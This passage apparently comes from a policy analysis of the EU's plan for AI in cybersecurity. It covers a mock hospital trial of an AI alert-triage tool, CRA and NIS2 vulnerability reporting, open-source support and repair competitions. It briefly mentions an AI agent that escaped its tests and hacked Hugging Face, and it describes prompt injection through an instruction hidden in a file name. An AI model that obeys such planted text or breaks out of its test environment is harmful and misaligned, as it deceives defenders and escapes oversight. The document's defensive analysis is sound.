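After ENISA admits the group, its engineers set up a mock hospital network with invented patients, so the test uses no real medical records. They simulate a week of normal activity and hide several attacks in it, including a login with a stolen password and ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. The attacks produce 50 of the 10,000 alerts. The engineers then run the group's current method and the AI tool on the same week.

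| Result | Current method | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts marked urgent | 1,000 | 300 |
| Attack alerts caught, out of 50 | 47 | 45 |
| False alarms | 953 | 255 |
| Staff time at ten minutes per urgent alert | 167 hours | 50 hours |

The tool saves about 117 hours a week, roughly the work of three full-time staff, but misses two more attack alerts. Whether the time saved justifies the extra misses depends on which alerts they are. If all five missed alerts came from the ransomware, the hospitals would have overlooked an entire attack. If they came from attacks that also set off other alerts, staff would probably have noticed those attacks anyway. The group should count missed attacks as well as missed alerts. It should also repeat the test with different attacks, because a difference of two out of 50 could easily be chance.

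The group should also try to trick the tool. An attacker who knows an AI model reads the alerts could hide an instruction in a file name, telling the model to treat the file as harmless. This is a form of prompt injection, one of the AI-specific risks the Commission wants organisations to assess.

The hospital group would see its own results in full. ENISA would combine them with results from other trials, though the Commission does not specify how much detail ENISA would receive. A company that had pledged a range might learn that AI tools cut false alarms by between 40% and 75% across five health-sector trials, but it should not learn how the hospital group's network is arranged or which weaknesses the engineers found. If only one hospital group had taken part, even an average for the health sector would reveal its results, so ENISA would have to wait for more trials or combine several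 sectors.

The choice of model also affects confidentiality. If the tool uses a closed model through an access key, it normally sends the alerts to servers outside the mock network. The shared rules need to cover this, especially if the engineers have copied details of the real network. An open model running on the group's own machines avoids the problem.

Even a careful trial leaves some doubt, because real hospitals are messier than mock ones. Before relying on the tool, the group would be wise to run it alongside its staff for a few weeks without letting it filter their alerts.

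### Progress and the JRC's new campus

Stanciuc (2026) reported on 9 October in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* that the two bodies were still building the platform together and that it was due by the end of the year. By early December, before that deadline, there was no known launch, invitation to participants or industry pledge.

The JRC also launched a Security Research and Innovation Campus on 10 September. Its purpose sounds similar, since the JRC describes the campus as bringing the security community together "to test technologies and deploy them swiftly" (*JRC launches Security Research and Innovation Campus*, 2026). But the JRC lists the campus's fields as internal security, border protection and strategic communication (*Security Research & Innovation Campus*). An April 2025 article on AlphaGalileo, a science news service, described the planned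 campus as an incubator for security technology that would bring researchers together with police and policymakers.

We found no public statement that gives the campus a role in the testing platform. The campus could plausibly host some of the work, because the JRC is responsible for both and Europol is a partner in the platform, but this is only a guess.

### The tests of Chinese open-weight models

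Three EU officials confirmed to *Politico* in October that ENISA and the JRC were already testing Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. According to Stanciuc, neither body had spoken about this work before. The reports do not connect these tests with the mock networks of the future platform.

The JRC's tests are part of a broader study that also covers leading American and European models. Maciej Berestecki, a Commission spokesman, said the study looks at the models' capabilities, limitations and risks. The JRC did not ask the Chinese developers for special access or licences. It runs the models on isolated, secure hardware, according to Business AM's *Europese agentschappen onderzoeken Chinese AI-modellen en hun veiligheidsrisico’s* (2026). The Commission does not use the models in its own work.

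This set-up stops a model from sending data to its developer, but it cannot by itself show that the model's answers are reliable. The study is not a security clearance either. A second Commission official told *Politico* that safety and security were not the main focus of the JRC's tests. This fits Berestecki's account, in which risk is one of several subjects, but it makes the study more like a general comparison of models than like either type of test in the plan.

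Less is known about ENISA's tests. Its executive director, Juhan Lepassaar, said the agency was testing a couple of Chinese models, and it already had access to advanced models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Business AM says ENISA uses the American models to look for software vulnerabilities on a large scale. Stanciuc reports only that the agency has access to them and that the best of them can find flaws at scale, so it is unclear how much searching ENISA does.

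ENISA has good reasons to test Chinese models, whatever it thinks of their makers. Criminals can download these models too, so testing them shows what attackers can do without needing anyone's permission. The models could also serve as a backup if the US government cut off access to American ones again.

A European backup would be politically easier. In October, the French company Mistral promoted its new Large 4 as the strongest open-weight model built outside China, implying that Chinese models are ahead. The same week, *Politico* reported that a large German technology company had dropped Mistral in favour of Chinese open models. Test results from ENISA and the JRC would help other companies facing that choice, but none had become public by early December.

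### Access, costs and shared results

Participants supply their own model access, so the most advanced trials will come from organisations that AI companies have already approved. Approval matters less for everyday defence, because sorting alerts probably does not require a restricted model, and open models need no approval.

The model is unlikely to be the main expense. If each of the hospital group's 10,000 alerts ran to 5,000 tokens, reading them all would cost about $400 a week at Mythos 5.2's starting price, plus the cost of the tool's answers. Preparing the network, designing the attacks and checking the results could take engineers weeks. Unlike a large hospital group, a small hospital with one security specialist could not spare that time. The organisations that most need advice about AI tools may therefore be the least able to take part, and the Commission offers them no money for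 it.

Small organisations will have to learn from other organisations' trials, which the plan makes difficult. Only companies that pledge environments have a chance of receiving aggregated results directly. Everyone else depends on ENISA publishing guidance based on what it learns.

The results may also be hard to combine because participants choose their own methods. If one hospital reports missed attacks and another reports hours saved, readers can't tell which approach works better. ENISA could fix this by asking every participant to report a few common measures, such as missed attacks, false alarms and staff time, while leaving the rest of the test to them.

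It will also need to keep the results up to date. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos 5 in about five months, so a model could be replaced before a three-month trial of it ends. Saving each scenario would let participants rerun it whenever a new version came out, with far less work than starting again.

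## Guidance against AI-powered attacks and faster patching

Most organisations will never run a trial on the testing platform. They will depend on the advice from ENISA promised in Key Action 4, and on warnings and fixes for particular flaws, which the Commission wants to speed up through Key Action 5. Neither action adds to the existing duties under the NIS2 Directive and the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), which set short deadlines for reporting security problems but no general deadline for installing a fix.

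### ENISA's advice since July

ENISA's main piece of advice, its July paper on frontier AI, ENISA (2026), began as an internal draft on 4 May, two months before the plan appeared. National incident response teams commented on it before publication. ENISA described its recommendations as "an initial set" and said it would expand them. As of early December, there was no sign of an expanded version or of newer ENISA guidance devoted to AI-powered threats. The agency published its threat report in September and its assessment of cybersecurity in the Union in November. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *AB Siber Güvenlik Ajansı*, the November report appears every two years and covers the EU's capabilities, threats and policy priorities, so it is of limited use to a security team looking for instructions.

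The July paper has separate recommendations for EU institutions, national authorities and defenders. At EU level, ENISA wants common benchmarks for testing models. It also suggests using anonymised incident reports and samples of malicious code to train European defensive AI, and says this data could be "leverage in procurement negotiations". This is one of the few concrete suggestions for what Europe could offer AI companies in return for access.

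ENISA advises national authorities to run their own scans of critical infrastructure for weaknesses. It also wants operators to confirm in annual audits that they meet minimum standards for zero trust, an approach in which a network checks every user and device each time they request access, even those already inside. Its main worry about the authorities is that a national team could receive more serious incident reports in a week than it can handle, because NIS2 requires many more organisations to report incidents just as AI makes incidents more frequent. ENISA recommends deciding in advance which incidents to handle first and where extra staff would come from.

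The most demanding advice is for defenders, who should assume that an attacker is already inside their systems, use AI to sort alerts while people review the results, and aim to detect and respond to attacks in under ten minutes. ENISA cites research by the security company Palo Alto Networks, which found that in 75% of breaches the logs contained enough evidence to detect the attack, but it was scattered across different tools and nobody acted on it.

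A bank with a round-the-clock security team might reach those times, but a small water company with one IT specialist will not. The paper has no separate recommendations for small organisations, although ENISA acknowledges that they need more support. The Commission says ENISA's guidance should consider smaller companies' needs. A short list of what to do first on a limited budget and without a night shift would probably help them more than anything ENISA has published on frontier AI so far.

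### The system for handling vulnerabilities

An example in the July paper shows why the Commission wants to upgrade this system. An unnamed company told ENISA that about 80 flaws in its products received a CVE number, the worldwide reference number for a known vulnerability, in the first quarter of 2025. A year later the quarterly figure was close to 500. When the company began using frontier AI tools, the figure rose to about 500 a day. At that rate, the company would pass the worldwide total for 2024, roughly 40,000, in under three months. This is only one company's account, and the daily figure may reflect a first sweep through old code. But a database built for the earlier numbers would struggle even if the true increase were far smaller.

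Key Action 5 covers five parts of the system:

| Part | What it does | What the Commission wants |
|---|---|---|
| EU Vulnerability Database | Lists known flaws, available fixes and signs of exploitation; run by ENISA | Readiness for AI-assisted discovery; better links to national and global databases |
| CRA Single Reporting Platform | Receives manufacturers' reports of exploited flaws and severe incidents | The same |
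| National disclosure policies | Explain how people can report a flaw privately and what happens next | Updates to address exploitation with AI |
| Guidance of the NIS Cooperation Group, in which member states coordinate their work on NIS2 | Advises governments on those policies | A revision |
| ISO/IEC 29147 and 30111 | International standards for receiving reports of flaws and for handling them | A review of whether they still suit current threats |

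The disclosure policies need the most rethinking. Many researchers who find a flaw give the manufacturer 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. That is reasonable if nobody else is likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. ENISA cites the Dutch cybersecurity centre's warning that autonomous AI agents remove this advantage of "private discovery". If a researcher found the flaw with a widely available model, a criminal could find it with the same model the next day. Shorter periods would put pressure on manufacturers, but researchers would also publish more flaws before a fix exists. Governments will have to choose between these risks, and the Commission does not say which it prefers.

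Changing the ISO/IEC standards would take longest, because the EU does not control them and international bodies usually need years to agree on a revision. A review makes sense, since the 2018 and 2019 editions date from well before a model could find thousands of flaws on its own.

The Commission also says that organisations must be able to rely on EU-wide guidance about which flaws to fix first, but it does not say who will write it or by when. The guidance could build on two existing tools that ENISA recommends. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to use a particular flaw soon. The Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) lets a manufacturer state, in machine-readable form, whether a flaw in a shared component affects its product. A company with 300 new flaws could use VEX to discard those that do not affect it and EPSS to rank the rest. ENISA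 warns, however, that attackers can chain several minor flaws into one working attack, so low-ranked flaws may still be dangerous.

Manufacturers have had to use the reporting platform since 11 September, under a requirement that the Cyber Resilience Act set long before the plan. As of early December, there was no known announcement of an upgraded database, revised disclosure guidance or a review of the standards.

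### Which flaws manufacturers must report

Article 14 of the CRA requires manufacturers to report two kinds of event, as Zorz (2026), in *EU cyber scores look healthy*, also notes: actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect the security of a product. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it" without the system owner's permission. A few cases show where the line runs:

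- An AI model finds a serious flaw and nobody has used it in an attack. The manufacturer does not have to report it, however dangerous it is.
- A researcher publishes working attack code, but there is no evidence that anyone has used it. The manufacturer still has no duty to report.
- A hired tester uses the flaw to break into a customer's network with the customer's permission. This does not count either.
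- Criminals use the flaw against one customer. The manufacturer must report it as soon as it has reliable evidence.
- An attacker breaks into the manufacturer's update server and could have added malicious code to the next update. This is a severe incident, and the manufacturer must report it even if the product itself has no flaw.

Attacks by AI agents that escape from tests are harder to classify. If an agent like the one that hacked Hugging Face used a flaw in a commercial product, the manufacturer would have to decide whether a "malicious actor" was involved even though nobody intended the attack, and reporting it would be the safer choice.

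Manufacturers may report any other flaw voluntarily. But ENISA will learn little from the compulsory reports about the many flaws that AI is uncovering, because most of them will reach the platform only if someone exploits them. This avoids collecting thousands of unfixed flaws in one place, which would be a very attractive target. ENISA therefore has to learn about these flaws in other ways, such as the conversations with industry that produced the example of 500 flaws a day.

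The reporting duty also covers products sold before the Act fully applies. The Act's fines apply only from 11 December 2027 and can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover for a missed report.

### One flaw, from discovery to a water company

Suppose that in January 2027 a security researcher uses an AI model to examine a remote-access gateway, a device that lets engineers log in to a company's systems from elsewhere. The model finds a way to log in without a password. A European manufacturer makes the gateway, and thousands of organisations use it, including a water company with 200 employees whose engineers use it to control pumping stations. The dates below are invented, but the duties and deadlines are those of the two laws.

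| Date | Who acts | What they do | Law | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Researcher | Reports the flaw privately to the manufacturer or the national response team | National disclosure policy under NIS2 | None in EU law |
| 13 January | Manufacturer | Confirms the flaw and starts on a fix | CRA, but only from December 2027 | None yet; later "without delay" |
| 18 January, 10:00 | Manufacturer | Learns that criminals have used the flaw against a customer; sends an early warning to the national response team and ENISA | CRA, Article 14 | 24 hours: 19 January, 10:00 |
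| 18 January | Manufacturer | Tells affected customers how to protect themselves | CRA, Article 14 | No fixed number of hours |
| 20 January | Manufacturer | Sends a fuller notification | CRA, Article 14 | 72 hours after learning of the attack: 21 January, 10:00 |
| 22 January | Manufacturer | Releases a patch, then sends a final report | CRA, Article 14 | For the report, 14 days after the fix: 5 February |
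| 26 January | Water company | Installs the patch | NIS2, Article 21 | None fixed |

In the first week, EU law puts little time pressure on anyone. The researcher follows a voluntary procedure, and the manufacturer has no duty under the CRA to produce a fix. From December 2027, the manufacturer will have to fix flaws without delay, but mainly in products it sells from then on. That duty won't cover a gateway from 2023 unless the manufacturer substantially changes it. Water companies often keep equipment for many years, so the CRA will require manufacturers to report exploited flaws in many of these companies' devices but not to fix them.

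On 18 January, the national response team passes the manufacturer's warning to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold, though it can temporarily withhold the details if sharing them would be dangerous. The manufacturer also alerts the water company, which switches off remote logins and sends engineers to the pumping stations instead. This is inconvenient, but it closes the security hole four days before a patch is available.

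Releasing the patch also creates a risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw, and AI makes this comparison much faster. Customers that have not yet installed the patch are then easier to attack than before. The water company still has good reason to take a few days, because a faulty update could stop the pumps. It tests the patch on a spare gateway over the weekend and installs it on the Tuesday.

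Article 21 of NIS2 requires the company to manage its risks, including by handling vulnerabilities, but sets no deadline for patching. The directive also lets national authorities issue binding instructions with time limits, so they could order water companies to install a particular patch within a week without any new EU law. If the Commission encouraged authorities to use this power, that would probably speed up patching more than several of the reviews listed under Key Action 5.

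If criminals had got into the water company's systems before it switched off remote logins, and had then seriously disrupted the supply, the company would also have had to meet the reporting deadlines in Article 23 of NIS2. It would have had to warn the national authority or response team within 24 hours of learning of the incident, send a fuller notification within 72 hours, and submit a final report within a month of that notification. Its few IT staff would have been writing these reports while trying to restore the water supply.

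The example also assumes a fairly capable company. ENISA places drinking water and wastewater in its "risk zone", along with health, railways and public administration, according to Digital Watch's *ENISA identifies risk zone sectors in EU cybersecurity assessment*. Many municipal suppliers with fewer than 50 employees fall outside NIS2, unless their government includes them for a special reason.

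### Scanning and test attacks through the Reserve

The water company might have found the exposed gateway earlier if someone had scanned its network from outside. The Commission wants member states to use the EU Cybersecurity Reserve for such work, including vulnerability scanning, automated penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for a way in) and risk monitoring, with recommendations on what to patch. The companies in the Reserve would advise the water company, which would still have to install the fixes.

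The company cannot apply to the Reserve itself. According to ENISA's questions and answers on the Reserve, requests come from national crisis authorities and response teams, or from CERT-EU on behalf of the EU institutions. The national authority then chooses which organisations in NIS2's critical sectors benefit. It could, for example, ask for a scan of every water company in one region.

The Reserve's budget is small for the number of users it has to cover. The agreement of August 2025 gives ENISA €36 million over three years to run the Reserve. (ENISA's activity report gives a lower total, €28.1 million, for all the agreements signed that year, and the reason for the difference is unclear.) Split evenly among the member states, €36 million would be about €440,000 a year each, and the EU institutions and Moldova can also use the Reserve.

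Only Reserve services left over from responding to incidents can go into preventive work, so a wave of AI-powered attacks would use up the capacity for scanning. Governments that want regular scans of their water companies will have to pay for most of them from national budgets and treat the Reserve as a supplement.

### Whether basic security is enough

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has provided the best recent evidence for the Commission's and ENISA's emphasis on security fundamentals. On 24 November it reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The Centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel,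 and said good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

That finding matters because by November attackers had been able to use capable models for months. It is consistent with ENISA's data on how intrusions begin. In the agency's 2025 threat report, about 60% of intrusions began with phishing and 21.3% with exploited vulnerabilities, according to Al Jundi's *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups, ENISA warns*. Phishing-resistant login methods are a familiar defence, and they work whether a person or a model wrote the email.

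The harder problem is the short time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation. According to Zorz's account of ENISA's November assessment, attackers may need only a few days to exploit a flaw after it becomes public, and sometimes only hours or minutes. In July ENISA had cited industry research in which the fastest cases took 15 minutes. The same research gave a median of 72 minutes from an attacker's first access to the theft of data. No water company can test and install a patch in 15 minutes, and when attackers exploit a flaw before its disclosure, there is no patch to install. Other basic measures still help in these cases, such as keeping the office network separate from the pumps so that an attacker who breaks into one does not automatically gain control of the other.

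Patching is much too slow even if the less alarming figures are right. In ENISA's survey, 45% of companies that manage IT for others took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, and 43% had gone a full year without a security assessment. If the water company in the example had relied on one of those slower providers to patch its gateway, it might have been exposed until late April.

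EU rules under NIS2 already require these providers to install security patches within a "reasonable time" after they become available. Three months is hard to call reasonable for a critical flaw that criminals are using. An earlier ENISA survey, described in HaystackID's *ENISA 2025 NIS Investments Report*, found that 28% of organisations took more than three months. That figure covers organisations in general, while the 45% covers only IT service providers, so the two do not show that patching has become slower. They suggest, however, that the companies many others rely on are among the slowest.

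National policies look much stronger than organisations' preparedness. In November, ENISA gave the EU an average cybersecurity score of 71.53 out of 100, with no country below 40. Zorz points out that the index measures national policy and practice and is a poor guide to how quickly a particular supplier patches. Member states scored almost 90 on managing supply chain risks, yet 37% of surveyed organisations called this the hardest NIS2 requirement to carry out. More than a third of those outside banking felt mostly unprepared.

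Member states had until 17 October 2024 to put NIS2 into national law, but in May 2025 the Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of the 27 because they had not reported doing so in full. More countries have since passed such laws, including Germany in December 2025, but *Cyber resilience before accession* (2026), a paper from the EU's security policy institute, EUISS, still called implementation uneven in May 2026. Where a country has no such law, its authority cannot use the directive to order a water company to patch.

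Basic security would therefore stop most of the AI-assisted attacks seen so far, but a large share of European organisations apply it too slowly. Basic security may also become less effective. ENISA expected open models to reach a level similar to the leading models within nine to twelve months, or between spring and summer 2027. If criminals can then find new flaws as easily as they now exploit known ones, the British finding could quickly go out of date. ENISA rates the threat as "substantial", but it has not yet included AI's effect in that rating.

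### The Commission's own automated defences

The Commission's IT department wants automated defences against some of the most dangerous attacks, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 14 October in *European Commission plans to use AI to respond faster to cyberattacks*, citing an undated internal document obtained by *Politico*. The department expects attacks that begin outside office hours, spread quickly or steal large amounts of data before staff can react, so it seems to think that faster work by people will not be enough.

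ENISA describes a similar problem, which it calls the "authority gap". Many organisations require a board to approve changes to important systems, but an attack may leave only minutes to decide. ENISA thinks critical service providers may have to let software install patches without waiting for approval and accept that an update will sometimes break something.

In its document, the Commission promises strict controls and says people will stay in charge. But a person probably could not approve each action if the purpose is to respond before staff can. It would be more workable for people to decide in advance what the system may do, such as cutting one infected computer off from the network at night, and to be able to reverse its actions in the morning. The version *Politico* received does not show whether the department has chosen this approach, because the Commission blacked out the situations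 in which the defences would act.

The department had asked for internal approval, but it was unclear in October whether it was already using any of these defences. The Commission did not answer *Politico*'s questions. The plan says that EU institutions "can lead by example" in using AI for security. A water company could learn a good deal from that example if the Commission published how often its system had stopped real attacks and how often it had cut off legitimate users, such as employees working late.

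## Open-source security and the Grand Challenge on repairing flaws

The Commission planned two measures to help fix software flaws, since warnings and reporting deadlines are of little use without fixes. Both measures should start by 31 December 2026. Fixing open-source software often falls to a handful of maintainers, many of them volunteers, and Key Action 6 is a campaign to support those who maintain critical projects. Key Action 7 is a competition, called a Grand Challenge, to build AI that helps repair flaws.

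### Why the plan starts with open-source software

The Commission wants to begin with open-source software because critical infrastructure relies on it heavily. It writes that "98% of the total codebase contains open source" and that about 80% of codebases in critical industries have a high- or critical-risk vulnerability. Both figures come from Black Duck's *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2026). Black Duck sells tools for finding open-source components and their flaws, so it has an interest in showing the problem is large.

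The Commission misstated the first figure. Black Duck audited 947 commercial codebases (a codebase is all the source code behind a product) between November 2024 and October 2025, and 98% of them contained some open-source software, which is very different from 98% of all code. The second figure is too low, if anything. The shares for the industries listed in the Commission's footnote range from 80% for internet and software infrastructure to 89% for energy, with a simple average of 86%.

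Black Duck's sample also doesn't represent critical infrastructure well. The company's customers wanted audits for takeovers, regulatory compliance and internal risk checks, and 415 of the codebases came from makers of business software. The energy figure covers energy and clean-technology companies that needed an audit, so it is weak evidence about the control systems in a power station.

The average codebase in the report had 581 known vulnerabilities, more than twice as many as a year earlier, but the median was only 78. Part of the rise comes from record-keeping. The team behind the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, began assigning its own CVE numbers in 2024, and the kernel's yearly total jumped from 290 to over 3,500. In SC Media's *Open-source vulnerabilities per codebase surge by 107%*, Saumitra Das of the security company Qualys says that most of the flaws are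 in components that other components bring in, several layers down. Meanwhile, the share of codebases with a high-risk flaw fell from 81% to 78%.

Even so, the report supports the Commission's basic point that almost every product depends on open-source code, much of which has known flaws. It also shows a limit of the campaign. Several old flaws in jQuery, a popular library for building websites, each turned up in at least a quarter of the codebases, although patches have been available for years. Helping jQuery's maintainers would not change that, because the companies using the library have not installed the fixes. And 93% of the codebases contained components that nobody had worked on for at least two years, so a sponsor might find no maintainer to help. The campaign will help projects most when their maintainers are active but overworked.

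### How the open-source campaign would work

Alongside the mapping planned in the EU's Open Source Strategy, ENISA will first draw up a preliminary list of the software that matters most, based on agreed criteria. It will run the pilot on components relevant to critical infrastructure. The criteria are not public. Popularity alone would be a poor criterion, since a little-known library that handles messages between railway signals could matter more than one that millions of websites use.

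ENISA will then match projects with sponsors, which can be member states, EU bodies such as CERT-EU, operators of critical infrastructure, manufacturers or anyone else who can help. Sponsors take part voluntarily and lend the maintainers skilled people or AI models and tools. Virkkunen said the aim is to help maintainers fix the most critical flaws in key projects. The plan does not mention paying the maintainers.

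Suppose a railway company depends on a library maintained by two volunteers, who have just received 40 AI-generated reports of possible flaws. (The numbers are invented.) The company lends them an engineer for two days a week. The engineer tries to reproduce each flaw and discards 15 reports that turn out to be wrong, then uses an AI model to draft patches for the other 25 and tests them. This saves the volunteers from checking all 40 reports themselves. They still review every patch and decide whether to accept it, because the Commission wants the campaign to reinforce the way open-source projects already work.

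The volunteers would need to trust the engineer, and attackers have exploited that kind of trust before. Black Duck found that 34% of the malicious open-source packages it identified were legitimate packages that attackers had taken over, often through a maintainer's account or a harmful change to the code. ENISA should check sponsors before introducing them to projects. It also needs confidentiality rules, because a sponsor would see unfixed flaws in software that its competitors use.

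Some companies may hesitate to lend engineers because they worry about becoming open-source stewards, a legal category the Cyber Resilience Act created for organisations that support particular projects over the long term. Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy and, in some cases, report exploited flaws, though they do not face the fines that manufacturers do. Lending an engineer for a few months probably would not make a railway company a steward, but a clear statement from the Commission on this point would make it easier to recruit sponsors.

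Lending AI tools may be difficult. A sponsor with access to a restricted model probably could not share it with two volunteers, because the AI company decides who may use it. ENISA's planned catalogue of AI-powered repair services could offer an alternative, but it is unclear who would pay for the services, and a volunteer with no budget gains little from a list of commercial products. Companies in the EU Cybersecurity Reserve can also scan the open-source components in critical infrastructure, though scanning alone would give maintainers more reports to handle.

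The Commission will use the pilot's results to decide how to run the Open Source Maintenance Instrument, a separate measure for maintaining open-source software. To tell whether the sponsors sped up the work, ENISA would need to record how long the chosen projects took to fix flaws before the sponsors arrived, and how many hours the maintainers spent supervising their helpers.

*How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reported in September that industry coalitions were already forming to secure open-source software. If ENISA worked with them, maintainers would not have to deal with several groups of helpers at once.

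### From the researchers' letter to the Grand Challenge

The idea of a European competition came from outside the Commission. On 19 March 2026, the Dutch Cyber Security Council, which advises the Dutch government, warned ministers that the Netherlands lacked the AI expertise to defend itself. According to Security Delta's *Dutch Cyber Security Council (CSR) Calls for Investment in AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), the council asked for political support for a Grand Challenge and saw opportunities to organise one with experts from countries such as Germany and France.

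In May, a group of professors and researchers from Dutch universities promoted an open letter calling for such a challenge. Security Delta's *AIxCC Launches Call for Support for the EU AI & Cybersecurity Grand Challenge* (2026) describes a challenge in which teams from universities and industry would study what AI can do for attackers, now and in the future, and build advanced defensive systems. The most important result would be the expertise people gained. Hundreds of researchers at European universities supported the letter, as did people in industry and the Dutch council.

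The Commission cites the letter in its footnotes and presents the Grand Challenge as an answer to it. It kept the idea of a European competition that brings researchers and companies together, and added operators of critical infrastructure and open-source communities. But it narrowed the task. The Commission, supported by the ECCC and working with ENISA, wants the competition to produce an AI system that helps security teams throughout remediation, from analysing a flaw to putting the fix in place. The plan's description of the challenge leaves out the study of offensive AI and treats expertise as a by-product.

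There is a good case for the narrower task. A competition that rewards better attacks could produce tools that criminals would want, and the Commission has assigned related work to the planned evaluation capacity and the training modules. But repair is hard to separate completely from attack, because the surest way to check a patch is to try to break in again. Teams will therefore have to study attacks even if attacks aren't in the rules. The loss of emphasis on people matters more, because an AI system can be out of date within a year and researchers who know how to build one can then build its replacement.

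The Commission has also described the scope inconsistently. The plan's main text calls the competition a challenge on "AI-assisted vulnerability remediation", while the list of key actions says only that it will help scale up European AI-powered cybersecurity solutions. The press release calls it a challenge on AI for cybersecurity. The rules could therefore be broader than the main text suggests.

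The Eclipse Foundation (2026), which supports open-source projects, suggested in May that AI could rank flaws by how easily attackers could exploit them, propose patches, summarise the effects for maintainers and write regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work. A system that did all of this well would be much more useful than one that only wrote patches.

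### The US AI Cyber Challenge

The United States has already held a similar competition. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, announced the AI Cyber Challenge in 2023, with $30.5 million in prize money. Teams had to build systems that could find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. The organisers planted artificial flaws in real projects so that they knew how many there were to find.

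The table below gives the results of the AI Cyber Challenge final, which covered 54 million lines of code (DARPA, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense*, 2025).

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 63 |
| Planted flaws found | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found by accident | 18 |
| Patches for real flaws | 11 |
| Average time to submit a patch | 45 minutes |
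| Average cost per task | About $152 |

DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws identified, but it is a share of all 63 planted flaws, of which the teams patched 43. They patched 80% of the 54 they found. DARPA also compares the $152 cost with the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay outsiders for reporting a flaw, but the $152 leaves out the cost of the two years that seven teams spent building their systems.

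The follow-up on the real flaws may be more useful to the Commission. *Hack to the Future*, by Woeste of the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, describes it. The fund hired specialists to check each candidate before anyone contacted a maintainer, and the specialists reproduced 27, more than DARPA had first counted. Some turned out not to be security problems. One project, for example, warns users that it may fail with an error on any document, so its maintainers did not count such errors as flaws. Other projects had already fixed theirs. Woeste concludes that an AI system should read a project's rules about what counts as a flaw before reporting anything.

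The systems continued to find vulnerabilities after the competition. FuzzingBrain found 62 in 26 projects, of which maintainers confirmed 43 and had patched 36. Team Atlanta's system, which won the competition, found another 25 in 16 projects. Maintainers had fixed nine of those and were working on eight more. DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open source, so European teams could build on them.

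### Whether repair is falling behind

The Commission justifies the Grand Challenge by saying that AI's ability to find flaws is improving faster than its ability to repair them, which gives attackers an advantage. The American results do not quite support this. Between the semifinal in 2024 and the final in 2025, the share of planted flaws that the systems found rose from 37% to 86%, while the share they patched rose from 25% to 68%. Patching improved by a larger factor, though from a lower level. More recently, CERT-EU pointed to CodeMender, a Google AI agent that had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects.

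Writing a patch is only part of a repair. Someone also has to confirm that the flaw is real, and the maintainers have to accept the change and release a new version. The best public evidence on how well these steps are working comes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving defenders access to Mythos. Anthropic reports some of the flaws its models find to open-source projects and publishes a running count. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, preserved the figures for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November.

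| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled over those five months, but the backlog tripled because Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. Some delay is normal, given the usual 90 days before publication, and many of the 5,087 flaws had been reported more recently than that. But at least 61% of the flaws reported by 22 May still had no known patch after more than five months, since the 629 patches could cover at most 39% of them.

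Harsher figures also circulated in November. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a blog post by VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, of which Anthropic had marked only 217 (about 0.6%) as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported the figure of 217 in the trade press.

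This comparison makes the repair work look worse than it is. Anthropic reports only some of what its models find, because people must check the findings first, and it says this check limits the pace. Maintainers cannot fix flaws that have not been reported to them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's own and concluded that some of the criticism is valid, while some depends on a reading that Anthropic's figures do not support. The ledger shows 217 fixes and the running count shows 629, so neither is exact. Neither includes what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products, so the figures cover only open-source software.

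VulnCheck's criticism of the quality of the reports is harder to dismiss. Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings are real flaws, but the maintainers of curl, a tool that many programs use to transfer data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. The ledger also contained 1,654 duplicates, and an earlier VulnCheck post found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. Maintainers spend time on invalid, duplicate and outdated reports without making their software safer.

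Anthropic wrote in its May update that some maintainers had asked it to slow down its reports. Woeste says low-quality reports are "plaguing" maintainers, which is why the fund checked the competition's findings first. People with different interests thus agree that human attention is scarce.

Not every unpatched flaw is an emergency. VulnCheck traced 442 CVE numbers to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two of those flaws. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier warned that something about the data seemed "fishy" and that Anthropic had released too few details for anyone to check it (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, 2026). By November this had improved, with about a fifth of the findings public, but outsiders still could not check most of them.

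Delays in fixing flaws have become more dangerous, especially for open-source projects, because their code and discussions are public. The programmer Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack before the project releases a fix, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026).

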